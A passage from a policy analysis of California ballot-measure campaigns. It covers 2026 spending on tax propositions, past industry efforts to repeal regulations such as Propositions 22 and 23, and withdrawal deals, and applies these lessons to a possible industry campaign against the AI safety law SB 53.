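The newest data in these studies are from 2008, and campaigns have grown much larger since. Campaigns spent nearly $1 billion on the 14 statewide measures Californians voted on in November 2026, the most in history, according to *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026). The state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC (2026), lists $894 million from the largest donors. That total leaves out smaller donors but counts some contributions more than once, because a committee that campaigns on several measures is listed under each one.

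About half of the money went into the dispute over Proposition 40, the billionaire tax from the health workers' union, and the two initiatives against it. Proposition 41 would have required state audits before certain tax measures could go to voters. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, including financial assets and business interests, according to the official summary in the California Attorney General's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*.

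The table uses the FPPC totals from November 18. It adds Proposition 3, which made an existing tax on high incomes permanent.

| Measure | Money for | Money against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40, billionaire tax | $32.4 million | $169.8 million | Failed, with 47.2% voting yes |
| Proposition 41, audits | $59.0 million | $33.4 million | Failed |
| Proposition 42, ban on wealth taxes | $159.4 million | $33.4 million | Ahead with 51.6% on November 9 |
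| Proposition 3, high-income tax | $79.9 million | No large committee | Passed, with nearly 59% in the early count |

The union's $32.4 million appears in the first three rows because a single committee campaigned for Proposition 40 and against the other two. On Proposition 40 alone, the No side had five times as much money as the Yes side. Counting the money behind Propositions 41 and 42 as part of the same fight raises the ratio to more than eleven to one. *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (The Santa Clara, 2026) gives similar totals, with $33.5 million for the tax and $378.4 million against. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million of the opposition money to Building a Better California, the committee that paid for most of the campaign.

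Most of the money against Proposition 40 came late. Through August 2, the California Secretary of State had recorded $31.4 million for the measure and $11.3 million against it. Building a Better California then put $158.5 million into the No campaign. Supporters raised almost nothing more, and their total also had to cover collecting signatures.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% and also rejected Proposition 41 (KGTV, *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports*, 2026). Proposition 42 had 54% of the vote with nearly 60% of ballots counted when *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that it had apparently passed. By November 9 its lead had shrunk to about three points, with ballots still to count.

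The billionaires' spending may have decided the result. Moving 2.8% of voters from No to Yes would have passed the tax, and the research suggests that a lopsided campaign can have an effect of that size. But nobody knows how Proposition 40 would have done without the No campaign. Polls showed support falling shortly before the election, but support for most initiatives falls, so the campaign may not have caused the drop.

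The academic estimates can't fill the gap either. Among competitive measures, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that an extra $100,000 moved the vote by about 0.9 points. Extrapolating that to $170 million gives an impossible shift of more than 400 points, even after adjusting for inflation. The estimate holds only near the average spending of its period, and 88% of the campaigns in the data spent less than $5 million in 1982–84 dollars. Under the study's square-root formula, an extra dollar at the No on 40 campaign's spending level would move the vote roughly a fifth as much as an extra dollar in an average No campaign.

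Voters had other reasons to vote no. Governor Newsom, the state teachers' union and Planned Parenthood opposed the tax, and Newsom endorsed Proposition 42. The state Democratic Party and labor federation supported the tax, so Democratic voters got mixed advice. The columnist Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, attributed the defeat to Californians' long record of voting against taxes.

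Proposition 3 complicates that account, because the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026), in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*, interpret the results as support for taxing the rich only in some forms. Campaign money could also explain the difference, since Proposition 3 had no well-funded opponents. But Proposition 3 also kept a tax that voters had first approved in 2012, while Proposition 40 would have created one that no state had tried. One election is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

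Proposition 41 better shows the limits of money. It lost even though the same donors spent $59 million on it in the same election and its opponents were mostly busy with another measure. Proposition 42 got nearly three times as much money and did better, but it also had the governor's endorsement and a simpler message, that it would protect retirement savings.

### Repealing a law and stopping one

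An initiative to repeal SB 53 would put the AI industry on the Yes side, where Proposition 41's sponsors lost. The initiative's sponsors would have to persuade a majority to change the law, and their support would probably fall several points during the campaign even if they outspent their opponents two to one. Early support in the low fifties would therefore be a warning sign. Sponsors could improve their chances by offering a mild replacement for SB 53 instead of a plain repeal, as the sponsors of Proposition 42 did when they presented a ban on wealth taxes as protection for pensions.

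The industry would find it easier to stop a stricter law. If a safety group put audits or licensing on the ballot, the industry would need only to create enough doubt to bring support below half, and support usually falls during a campaign anyway. The companies could also wait for polls before deciding how much to spend, as the No side on Proposition 40 appears to have done. A group with $30 million would have good reason to fear an opponent that could raise five times as much in three months.

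In a referendum, it is less clear which side benefits from voters' caution. A company that petitions against a new law wants voters to reject it, so on the old ballots it was on the No side, which caution favored. With the newer "Keep the law" wording, caution may favor the law instead. The research offers little help, because only eight of the 137 measures that de Figueiredo and colleagues studied were referenda.

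The greatest danger to SB 53 from an initiative is that nobody would pay to defend it. The law's benefits are spread across the public, while its costs fall on a few companies. Measures with that pattern tend to draw plenty of industry money for repeal and little against it. Safety groups, unions and the law's other supporters would not have to match the industry's spending, but they would need enough money to reach most voters with the case for No. Without it, a repeal campaign could look more like the Proposition 71 campaign, with $35 million on one side and almost nothing on the other.

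## When industries asked voters to undo a regulation, who won?

Industries have lost most of the well-known contests in which they asked voters to undo a regulation. The table below covers nine, eight in California and one in Washington State, and the side attacking the regulation won three. Some were plain repeals, which cancel or suspend a law without replacing it, and others were substitutions, which replace a rule with one the sponsor wrote.

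The sponsors' total for Proposition 23 comes from Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 23, Suspension of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Law Initiative (2010)*, and the plastic bag figures come from its *California Proposition 67, Plastic Bag Ban Veto Referendum (2016)*. For Proposition 22, the table adds up only the ten largest gifts to each side in the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020), so the full totals were higher.

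| Contest | Rule at stake | Sponsor | Money on the sponsor's side | Money on the other side | Question to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 16, June 2010 | Local governments' freedom to start public electricity service | Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | $44.2 million | About $90,000 | Require a two-thirds local vote first? | Failed, 47.3% yes |
| Proposition 23, 2010 | AB 32, the state climate law | Oil refiners Valero and Tesoro | $10.6 million | About $31 million | Suspend the law until unemployment falls to 5.5% for a year? | Failed, 38.5% yes |
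| Proposition 67, 2016 (referendum) | SB 270, the plastic bag ban | Plastic bag makers | $2.9 million, shared with Proposition 65 | $2.0 million | Approve the ban? | Ban kept, 53.3% yes |
| Proposition 65, 2016 | Bag fees that SB 270 left with stores | Plastic bag makers | As above | As above | Send the fees to an environmental fund? | Failed, 46.1% yes |
| Proposition 11, 2018 | Break rules for private ambulance crews | American Medical Response | More than $20 million | Almost nothing | Make crews stay on call during breaks? | Passed, about 60% yes |
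| Proposition 22, 2020 | AB 5, the law on who counts as an employee | Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates | $180 million in the ten largest gifts | $8.4 million in the ten largest gifts | Exempt the companies from giving drivers employee benefits? | Passed, 58.6% yes |
| Proposition 25, 2020 (referendum) | SB 10, which ended cash bail | Bail bond industry | Several million dollars | Several million dollars | Approve the law? | Law overturned, about 54% no in the early count |
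| Proposition 31, 2022 (referendum) | SB 793, the ban on selling flavored tobacco | Tobacco companies | More than $20 million | More, mostly from Michael Bloomberg | Approve the ban? | Ban kept, about 63% yes |
| Initiative 2117, Washington, 2024 | A cap on emissions with tradable permits | A committee funded mainly by Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager | Shared with other initiatives | More than $15 million | Repeal the program and bar any carbon credit trading? | Failed, about 38% yes |

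In the three referenda, a yes vote kept the law. Two other rows fit the pattern only loosely. PG&E wanted to protect its market from public competitors rather than escape a duty of its own, and the Washington campaign depended more on one wealthy donor than on any industry.

### Proposition 22: an exemption with benefits attached

California's legislature passed AB 5 in 2019 to stop companies from misclassifying employees as independent contractors, who get no sick leave, overtime or unemployment insurance. Under AB 5, a worker is a contractor only if the company can show that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Uber would struggle to show that driving passengers falls outside its usual business. In October 2020, a state appeals court barred Uber and Lyft from treating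 their drivers as contractors.

Five of the companies gave $110 million to the campaign for Proposition 22 over three days in late October 2019, two months before AB 5 took effect. Four of them added $70 million on a single day in September 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 22* (2020) called the spending a national record for a ballot measure. Total contributions for and against reached $226 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters embrace special rules for app-based drivers, reject rent control plan*.

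The companies presented the exemption as something drivers wanted. They named the initiative the Protect App-Based Drivers and Services Act, and its first stated purpose was to protect Californians' right "to choose to work as independent contractors." In its short argument in the state voter guide, the campaign claimed that drivers favored independence by four to one. It also promised to save hundreds of thousands of jobs and to give drivers new benefits and guaranteed earnings.

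The presidents of a small business association, a drivers' alliance and the Los Angeles NAACP signed the official argument for the measure, and no company executive did, according to *Proposition Summary* (2020). CBS News reported that Mothers Against Drunk Driving also endorsed the measure because ride-hailing had helped to reduce drunk driving. Some drivers opposed it, including Jerome Gage, who drove for Lyft. He wrote in the voter guide that billion-dollar companies shouldn't "pick and choose the laws they follow or write their own," according to the California Secretary of State.

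The benefits were real, though smaller than an employee's. The comparison below relies mainly on *Proposition 22* (2020), which the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, wrote for voters.

| | An employee under state law | A driver under Proposition 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Minimum wage for all hours, plus overtime | 120% of the local minimum wage for time spent driving, nothing for waiting |
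| Injury at work | Workers' compensation | Company-paid medical costs and some lost income |
| Health insurance | Whatever the employer must offer | A stipend for drivers who normally drive more than 15 hours a week |
| Sick leave | Paid | None |
| Unemployment insurance | Yes | None |
| Rest | Required breaks | No more than 12 hours' work in 24 for any one company |

The pay guarantee can amount to less than the minimum wage because it covers only driving time. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that drivers spend about a third of their time waiting. If the local minimum wage is $15, a driver must earn at least $18 for each hour of driving. A driver who works nine hours and drives for six is guaranteed $108, or $12 for each hour worked. At that rate of waiting, the guarantee equals 80% of the minimum wage, whatever the local minimum is, before car expenses.

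The companies also had to prohibit discrimination, adopt sexual harassment policies, check drivers' criminal records and provide safety training. In return they avoided the costs of ordinary employment, which the analyst put at about 20% of the usual cost of an employee. Each company could expect these savings every year, so even a $226 million campaign could pay for itself.

### How Proposition 22 locked its terms in

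Legislative amendments needed a seven-eighths vote and had to be consistent with the initiative's purpose. The initiative defined any change to the section making drivers contractors as inconsistent with that purpose. Legislators could therefore adjust the benefits by that margin but could not change the exemption without going back to voters.

If judges struck down the contractor section, another clause would void the rest of the initiative, so the companies would not have to keep paying the new benefits they had offered in exchange for the exemption.

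Four individuals and the Service Employees International Union sued over Proposition 22 in February 2021. They relied on a clause in the state constitution that gives the legislature power "unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" over workers' compensation, the system that pays people injured on the job. Proposition 22 took drivers out of that system and made it hard for legislators to put them back. A trial judge in Alameda County struck down the whole initiative, reasoning that voters had to amend the constitution to restrict this power. A divided appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023.

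On July 25, 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor section in *Castellanos v. State of California*. Writing for the court, Liu (2024) reasoned that "unlimited" could not be read literally, because the legislature would then also be free of the governor's veto. Voters had added the word in 1918 to protect the existing compensation system from legal attack, and nothing in that year's ballot materials suggested that they meant to give up their own power to make law. Liu also refused to give the legislature a "first-mover advantage" for having passed AB 5 before the initiative.

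The court did not decide whether legislators could give drivers workers' compensation through a separate law, or whether the seven-eighths rule is valid where it restricts the legislature's power over workers' compensation. California's attorney general had conceded that the rule might be "constitutionally problematic" in that situation. The appeals court had already struck down two provisions that classed other kinds of law as amendments, one of which covered laws that let an organization represent drivers. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law allowing ride-hailing drivers to unionize while remaining contractors.

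The ruling makes it less likely that courts would save SB 53 from an industry initiative. The drivers lost even though they could rely on an unusually strong constitutional clause, and the constitution has no such clause for AI. Courts also interpret the initiative power broadly and resolve reasonable doubts in its favor. A challenge to an AI initiative would probably have a better chance against its amendment rules than against its substance.

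### Proposition 23: who paid to suspend the climate law

AB 32, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed in 2006, required California to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. Proposition 23 would have suspended the law until unemployment stayed at or below 5.5% for four quarters in a row. That had happened only three times since 1976, and unemployment was about 12% during the campaign, so the suspension would have worked much like a repeal.

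Proposition 23 began as a bill by Dan Logue, a Republican assembly member, which died in committee on a 3–6 vote. A political lawyer then filed versions designed to "attract more funding," according to E2's *Defeating California's Dirty Energy Initiative* (2010). E2, a network of environmentally minded business people, is an interested party because it helped run the campaign against the measure, but its details on donors mostly match the official records.

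| Largest donors for Proposition 23 | Amount | Largest donors against | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valero | $4.1 million | Thomas Steyer, investor | $5.0 million |
| Tesoro | $1.5 million | National Wildlife Federation | $3.0 million |
| Flint Hills Resources, part of Koch Industries | $1.0 million | John Doerr, venture capitalist, and Ann Doerr | $2.1 million |
| Marathon Petroleum | $0.5 million | Natural Resources Defense Council | $1.9 million |
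| Adam Smith Foundation | $0.5 million | Sierra Club | $1.7 million |

Oil companies supplied 93% of the money for the measure, and more than 70% came from outside California. *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (Biber, 2013) explains why Valero and Tesoro paid. They refined oil but did not produce it, so they depended on thin refining margins that a fall in gasoline use would hurt. They had also invested in refineries for heavy, high-sulfur crude, which a planned fuel standard under AB 32 would have penalized.

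Other large businesses did not join them. Chevron, which has refineries in the state, stayed neutral, perhaps because it had already spent heavily on efficiency. Shell opposed the measure, according to E2. PG&E, which had invested in renewable energy, gave $500,000 to defeat it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had led the opposition to AB 32 in 2006, took no position.

Individuals gave about 60% of the defenders' money. Donors with clear ties to clean technology, including some of those individuals, gave at least 30%. Sergey Brin, who later helped fund the fight against the billionaire tax, gave $200,000 to protect the climate law.

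Much of this money arrived late. According to E2, the defenders had raised about $650,000 by the end of April 2010, when the sponsors had $2 million, and still only about $7 million by mid-September. They had $23 million by October 18, when the sponsors seemed stuck at $9 million. Logue had predicted a $50 million campaign. The sponsors advertised mainly in small and medium-sized markets, and E2 reported that they stopped their ads for a time in October.

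### How the Proposition 23 ballot title read

Jerry Brown, who wrote the title of Proposition 23 as attorney general, was also running for governor in 2010. *Suspends Air Pollution Control Laws* (2010) records that the petition title described AB 32 as laws that applied to "major polluters." The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which supported the measure, sued over the wording. A Sacramento judge ordered changes on August 3, and Legal Planet's *Judge orders changes in ballot language for Proposition 23* (2010) describes three of them.

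| Attorney general's wording | Wording after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Suspends "air pollution control laws" | Suspends "implementation of air pollution control law (AB 32)" |
| "Major polluters" | "Sources of emissions" |
| Requires the state to "abandon" the law | Requires the state to "suspend" it |

The sponsors got most of what they asked for, but the final title still mentioned air pollution control and emissions "that cause global warming." It also included an official estimate that helped them, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide*, that passing the measure would bring a "likely modest net increase in overall economic activity."

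The defenders feared the revised wording. E2 reported that the defenders' own September polling on that wording showed a race too close to call. One public poll that month had the measure behind by 11 points, and another had it ahead by one. By mid-October support was 37% and opposition 48%, and nearly everyone still undecided seems to have voted no.

### Why Proposition 23 lost

Party loyalty explains part of the result. Biber compared counties and found that the vote for governor was by far the best predictor of the vote on Proposition 23. But the measure also lost in several counties where registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats, including Placer, Butte and San Diego. It received a smaller share of the vote than the Republican candidates for governor and senator.

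On the day they rejected Proposition 23, Californians also rejected a vehicle fee to pay for state parks and passed a measure, which environmental groups opposed, that made it harder to raise government fees. A general preference for green policy therefore can't explain why Proposition 23 did so much worse than other measures that environmentalists opposed.

Several features of the campaign may explain the outcome. Defenders outspent sponsors by about three to one, called the measure the "Dirty Energy Proposition" and tied it to Texas oil companies in every message. Their polling suggested that climate change would not persuade undecided voters, so they talked about air quality, local jobs and outside money. Those themes worked partly because few California companies supported the measure. But in E2's April poll, more voters were willing to back the measure than oppose it when it was described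 as a jobs initiative.

Voters often judge a ballot measure by who backs it. Biber cites a study of the 1988 election, when Californians faced five competing initiatives on car insurance. Voters who knew which groups supported each initiative used that knowledge to identify and reject the insurers' proposals. Voters could easily apply the same reasoning to Texas refiners.

These causes are hard to separate because they occurred together. The hostile message reached voters because the defenders had money, and they had money partly because large companies stayed out of the campaign. Biber argues that decades of energy policy had created businesses with a reason to defend AB 32, or at least not to attack it. The county data neither confirm nor refute this. A county's renewable energy production did not correlate with its vote, but county data can't show how individuals decided.

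### What a losing referendum can buy

Industries have gained from referenda even when voters kept the law. SB 270 would have banned single-use plastic bags at large grocery stores from July 1, 2015, but bag makers qualified a referendum early that year, which put the ban on hold until the November 2016 election. Legal Planet's *Referendum Politics* (2015) calculated that $3.2 million of spending had bought a 16-month delay, and predicted that the companies would earn much more than that from bag sales during the delay.

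A rough calculation supports the prediction. Mark Murray of Californians Against Waste, which campaigned for the ban, told AlterNet (2016) that Californians threw away more than 12 billion plastic bags a year, or 16 billion in 16 months. Suppose the ban would have prevented only a quarter of those, since many cities already had bans and small stores had an extra year to comply. The companies would have recovered their $3.2 million by earning 0.08 cents on each of the 4 billion bags.

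The companies' total spending was higher. AlterNet reported that the four largest contributors had given $5.8 million by mid-2016, about $3 million more than Ballotpedia records for the same companies. AlterNet's figure probably includes the petition drive, because the difference is close to the $2.9 million that Ballotpedia says they spent on signatures. To cover $5.8 million, the companies would still have needed only about 0.15 cents a bag.

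Governor Brown's spokesman called the petition "a cynical ploy" by out-of-state interests "desperate to delay a ban," Medical Xpress (2015) reported. The petition did delay the statewide ban, but city and county bans stayed in force and covered 151 local jurisdictions by October 2016. Cities have not regulated frontier models, so a referendum against a state AI law would leave no such local rules in place.

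The bag makers also tried to win through a second measure, Proposition 65, which would have sent bag fees to an environmental fund instead of leaving them with grocers, who supported the ban. Legislative committees warned that, under the measure's competing-measure clause, a court might void the ban if both measures passed and Proposition 65 got more votes. The committees asked whether the clause was "another strategy to repeal SB 270." Proposition 65 failed, with a million fewer yes votes than the ban.

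Tobacco companies lost their referendum on SB 793 but delayed the law by nearly two years. Newsom signed it in August 2020, and its ban on selling most flavored tobacco in stores was due to start on January 1, 2021. The referendum suspended the law until voters approved it in November 2022, and it took effect that December. In the meantime, the companies could keep selling menthol cigarettes wherever a local ban didn't apply. The bail industry delayed SB 10 for almost as long, and voters then overturned that law.

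A delay is worth most to a company when the law would stop it from selling something. SB 53 doesn't do that, but a law that required a license before release would. During a two-year suspension, a developer could also release several generations of models before the law applied to any of them.

### What winners and losers had in common

The table below sorts the nine contests by two traits that are fairly easy to observe. "Heavily outspent" means the sponsor had at least several times as much money as its opponents.

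| | Sponsor won | Sponsor lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or suspension | Proposition 25 | Propositions 23, 31 and 67, Initiative 2117 |
| Substitute or new rule | Propositions 11 and 22 | Propositions 16 and 65 |
| Opponents heavily outspent | Propositions 11 and 22 | Proposition 16 |
| Opponents had comparable money or more | Proposition 25 | Propositions 23, 31, 65 and 67, Initiative 2117 |

Measures that offered a substitute for a regulation did better than repeals, but offering voters a benefit was not enough to win. In 1990 the timber industry sponsored its own forestry initiative, Proposition 138, to compete with a strict one from environmentalists, and 71% of voters rejected it. In 2022 gambling companies promised that legal online sports betting would help pay for homeless services. Their measure had 16% of the vote when the Los Angeles Times published *Money for nothing and other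 tales of how California propositions fared*, and a consultant for its opponents said voters did not believe the promise.

Propositions 11 and 22 promised benefits to the workers whose protections they reduced. Proposition 11 removed a rule on breaks for private ambulance crews and, as the teachers' union CFT pointed out, relieved their employers of past liability for unpaid breaks. It also required employers to provide emergency training and mental health services. Voters may find a sponsor's offer more believable when it goes to the people the law protects. An AI company could do the same by keeping SB 53's published safety plans, adding a popular protection for users, and dropping the duties it disliked.

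A weak substitute can help an industry defeat a stronger measure even if the substitute also fails. Both forestry initiatives failed in 1990. In 2022, two rival sports betting measures failed after their sponsors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on negative advertising that left voters confused and fed up, according to the political scientist Kimberly Nalder. A company that only wanted to stop a stricter AI law would be content with that outcome.

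Opponents without money lost two of three contests. The exception was Proposition 16, which lost by more than 5 points even though PG&E outspent its opponents by 500 to 1 and the June ballot attracted relatively many Republican voters, whose party supported the measure. It lost by 16 points in the counties that PG&E served, while other counties supported it, which suggests that people who knew the company trusted it least. Frontier AI developers have customers everywhere, so they could not count on voters being unfamiliar with them.

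Ballot wording does not explain which industries won. Proposition 22 passed even though its title said that it "exempts" companies "from providing employee benefits to certain drivers," which is nearly the argument its opponents were making. The sponsors of Proposition 23 won a more favorable title in court, but the measure lost by 23 points. Wording may still move a few percent of voters, but neither contest was close enough for that to matter.

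How much attention voters pay is harder to measure. One indicator is the share of people casting a ballot who vote on the measure, but that was about 94% for Propositions 16 and 23 and 93% for Proposition 67, too similar to show a difference in attention. How directly a measure affects daily life may be a better indicator. Many Californians used ride-hailing apps and could imagine losing them, while more than three-quarters of likely voters had not heard of Proposition 23 at the start of September. SB 53 would be even less familiar, giving whichever campaign describes it first more room to shape opinion.

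The governor often influenced the result. Schwarzenegger made defeating Proposition 23 his main cause in the 2010 election, and E2 credits him with persuading many companies to stay out. In 2022 Newsom led the campaign against Proposition 30, a tax on multimillionaires to subsidize electric vehicles. Lyft had given nearly $48 million to support the measure, which led in early polls. Newsom called it "corporate welfare" in advertisements, and it trailed 59% to 41% after the election. Ann Ravel, who once led the state's campaign finance agency, thought he had misled voters about how much Lyft would gain.

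A governor may help the industry by staying neutral, as Newsom did on Proposition 22, but his support for SB 10 did not stop voters from overturning it. Many people who wanted to end cash bail sided with the bail industry because they objected to the law's formulas for predicting whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. SB 53 could face a similar problem if groups that consider it too weak decide not to defend it.

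Nine contests are too few to show which of these traits matters most. If three wins fell at random among the nine, the four substitutes would get at least two of them about 40% of the time, and the three sponsors with heavily outspent opponents would do so about 23% of the time. The traits also overlap, since Propositions 11 and 22 were both substitutes with poorly funded opponents. Industries also choose which laws to attack and when, and some withdraw their measures before a vote, so the contests that reach the ballot may be the ones where the two sides disagreed most about who would win.

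## How do ballot threats change laws without a vote?

Sponsors can change a law without a public vote through a withdrawal deal, in which they pull a ballot measure in return for legislation. CalMatters (2026) called this "a dance that happens every election cycle" in California. Since 2018, these deals have produced laws on soda taxes, data privacy, restaurant wages, workplace lawsuits and car crashes. An AI company could try the same with SB 53, and its main expense before bargaining would be collecting signatures.

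### How the bargaining works

1. A sponsor writes a measure that legislators or a rival group would hate to see pass, and pays to collect signatures.
2. The counties find enough valid signatures, so everyone knows that the measure will go to voters unless the sponsor pulls it.
3. The sponsor negotiates a bill with its opponents, legislative leaders and the governor's staff, mostly in private.
4. The legislature passes the bill before the Secretary of State certifies the ballot in late June.
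5. The sponsor files a notice of withdrawal by 5 p.m. on certification day.

The deadline leaves little time for objections. A bill must be public for 72 hours before legislators can act on it (Manatt, *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative*, 2018), so negotiators have to settle the text several days before the deadline. These talks often overlap with negotiations over the state budget, which legislators also finish in June.

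Late bargaining over California initiatives began with SB 1253, a 2014 act. Previously, sponsors could withdraw a measure only until they filed their petition, according to the California Legislature's *Initiative measures* (2014). They had to decide before anyone knew whether they had enough signatures, when their threat was weakest. SB 1253 moved the certification of initiatives to the 131st day before the election and let sponsors withdraw until then. Its author, Senate leader Darrell Steinberg, said it allowed for "the possibility of reasoned compromise," according to the League of Women Voters of California.

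SB 1253 also made it a crime for an initiative's sponsor to seek or accept money, or anything else of value, for withdrawing the measure after filing. But the California Elections Code's *Section 9604* (2025) expressly permits bargaining for legislation, so a company could legally drop an initiative in exchange for a law that saves it $500 million.

Since 2024, sponsors have also been able to file a withdrawal that takes effect only if a particular bill becomes law before certification. If legislators amend the bill after the sponsors file, the withdrawal lapses. Sponsors no longer have to withdraw first and trust the legislature to pass the agreed bill.

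### Soda taxes

In 2018 the soda industry won a ban on new local soda taxes in California by threatening a ballot initiative that would have required a two-thirds local vote for every local tax increase and a two-thirds vote of the legislature for certain state fees. About half of the local tax measures that voters had approved since 2012 had received less than two-thirds of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018).

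Legislators unveiled the compromise, AB 1838, on a Saturday evening. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the following Thursday, and the sponsors withdrew their initiative minutes later. The law barred cities and counties from adopting new soda taxes until 2031. Four Bay Area cities kept their existing taxes, but Santa Cruz, which had voted that week to put one on its November ballot, could not go ahead.

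Brown said mayors across the state had called him to support the deal because the initiative alarmed them. Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, voted against the deal but called his colleagues' support for it reasonable. He said the industry was "aiming basically a nuclear weapon at governing in California." Some Republicans objected that a million people had signed a petition for lower taxes and got a ban on soda taxes instead.

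The industry spent $8.9 million on the initiative, according to KFF Health News' *Another Soda Tax Bill Dies. Another Win for Big Soda*, or about $700,000 for each year of the ban. In 2021, a bill to restore cities' power to tax soda stalled in an Assembly committee without a hearing. The legislature could have lifted the ban by majority vote, but the industry was still lobbying and donating to most of its members.

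### The privacy initiative

Public-interest sponsors can use the same pressure. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a 2018 initiative that would have given consumers rights over the data that companies hold on them and made companies more liable for data breaches. Large technology and communications companies were preparing to fight it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28.

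Legislators rewrote AB 375, a privacy bill that BakerHostetler's *California Legislative Effort to Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) called previously dead. It passed 69–0 in the Assembly and 36–0 in the Senate, and Brown signed it hours before the deadline, according to Capitol Weekly's *Brown signs data privacy bill; ballot fight avoided*. The new law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, let people find out what data a company had collected about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The law firm Hunton (2018) noted that some of the act's disclosure duties went further than the initiative's.

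The companies accepted a law they had not wanted but avoided one that legislators might be unable to change. They also got 18 months before it took effect, and legislators promised to use that time to fix problems, especially with consumers' right to sue. Legislators soon published a first round of amendments. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Mactaggart and his two partners knew when they agreed to the trade that legislators would amend the law. Mactaggart returned to voters in 2020 with Proposition 24, which restricts how legislators can amend the privacy rules.

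A safety group could try this with AI. It would need signatures for a measure that developers feared more than a bill, and it might then have to defend the bill every year.

### Fast-food wages

In 2022 California created a council that could raise the minimum wage in fast-food chains to as much as $22 an hour. Restaurant companies qualified a referendum for the ballot, which suspended the law until November 2024, and by July 2023 they had announced $50 million for the campaign. According to CalMatters (2023), unions and their allies in the legislature responded with threats of their own. One bill would have made chains legally responsible for labor violations in franchised restaurants. The budget also revived a dormant state commission with power over wages, and opponents could not challenge its decisions by referendum.

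Even after SB 1253, the Secretary of State certified a referendum as soon as it had enough signatures, so the restaurants could not withdraw theirs. The legislature quickly passed AB 421, an urgency statute that moved certification of referenda to the same late deadline as initiatives. Newsom signed it on September 8, 2023. On September 11, the date on the two sides' agreement, Southard (2023) told the counties in *Voiding of Certificate of Qualification for Referendum #1939* that the fast-food referendum's certificate was void.

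The first item in the National Restaurant Association's *Term Sheet* (2023) is the repeal of the 2022 law. The replacement, AB 1228, had different terms.

| | 2022 law | 2023 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Up to $22 an hour, set by the council | $20 an hour from April 2024 |
| Chains covered | 100 or more locations nationwide | 60 or more |
| Rules on working conditions | The council could write some | The council recommends them to state agencies |
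| Local fast-food wages | Cities and counties could set higher ones | Banned until 2029 |

The unions also gave up the liability bill and the commission. The restaurants gave up their chance of paying no increase in return for avoiding a campaign that would have cost them at least $120 million, according to the National Restaurant Association's *QSR Legislative Agreement*.

A rough calculation shows why the industry settled. Fast-food workers averaged about $19 an hour in December 2022, so the deal raised pay by about $1. Losing the referendum might have raised it by about $3, to $22, and winning would have meant no raise. On wages alone, the industry needed better than a two-in-three chance of winning to prefer a vote, even if the campaign had been free. This assumes the council would have gone straight to $22, which it might not have.

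Small business owners had no part in the talks. John Kabateck, who represented many of them as state director of the National Federation of Independent Business, asked legislators to reject the deal and said his members had looked forward to the referendum.

### Lawsuits by workers and crash victims

The Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue over labor violations for themselves and their coworkers, and collect penalties that would otherwise go to the state. Business groups qualified an initiative for the 2024 ballot that would have effectively repealed it. Newsom's office mediated for months without much progress, then pushed harder in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot battle averted* (2024).

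The compromise kept the act but capped penalties at 15% of the normal amount for employers that had tried to comply before receiving notice of a claim, and at 30% for those that fixed the problem afterwards. To bring a claim, employees had to have suffered the violation themselves within the past year. In return, labor won a higher penalty for malicious violations, court orders requiring employers to change their practices, and an increase in the workers' share of penalties from 25% to 35%.

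Workers can receive less penalty money despite their larger share. For example, they would previously have received $250,000 of a $1 million penalty. If the employer fixes the problem after notice, it now owes at most $300,000, so workers receive at most $105,000. They may still do better overall if they get their back pay sooner, which is what the unions said they wanted. Governor Newsom's office (2024) announced that he had signed the bills on July 1, four days after the withdrawal deadline, so the sponsors had to give up their measure before the bills became law.

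Uber began the next large contest with a proposed constitutional amendment for November 2026. It would have capped lawyers' fees by guaranteeing people hurt in car crashes at least 75% of any money they won, and it would have limited what they could recover for medical costs. It would have applied to every car crash in the state, not just those involving Uber. The trial lawyers qualified an initiative that would have made ride-hailing companies more liable for sexual assaults on passengers.

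Uber's fund grew from about $33 million in April, by IVN's count, to $78 million in June. The lawyers had about $77 million. The two sides announced a deal on June 18 and said both measures would go ahead if it did not become a bill within a week, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Daily Journal's *Newsom signs rideshare compromise bill, averting costly ballot fight* (2026) reports that the legislature unanimously passed SB 623 on June 25 and Newsom signed it within hours.

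California's SB 623, which covers crashes from January 1, 2027, gave Uber limits on medical liens, under which doctors treat a crash victim and collect their fee from the settlement. In claims against ride-hailing companies, victims can recover such fees only up to the 70th percentile of local charges for the same service. Lawyers also may not send clients to clinics they own. Uber did not get the cap it wanted on lawyers' fees or its limits on other car crash cases, and it must check drivers' backgrounds every year. Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues (2026) concluded in *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery* that the law largely preserved the lawyers' business model.

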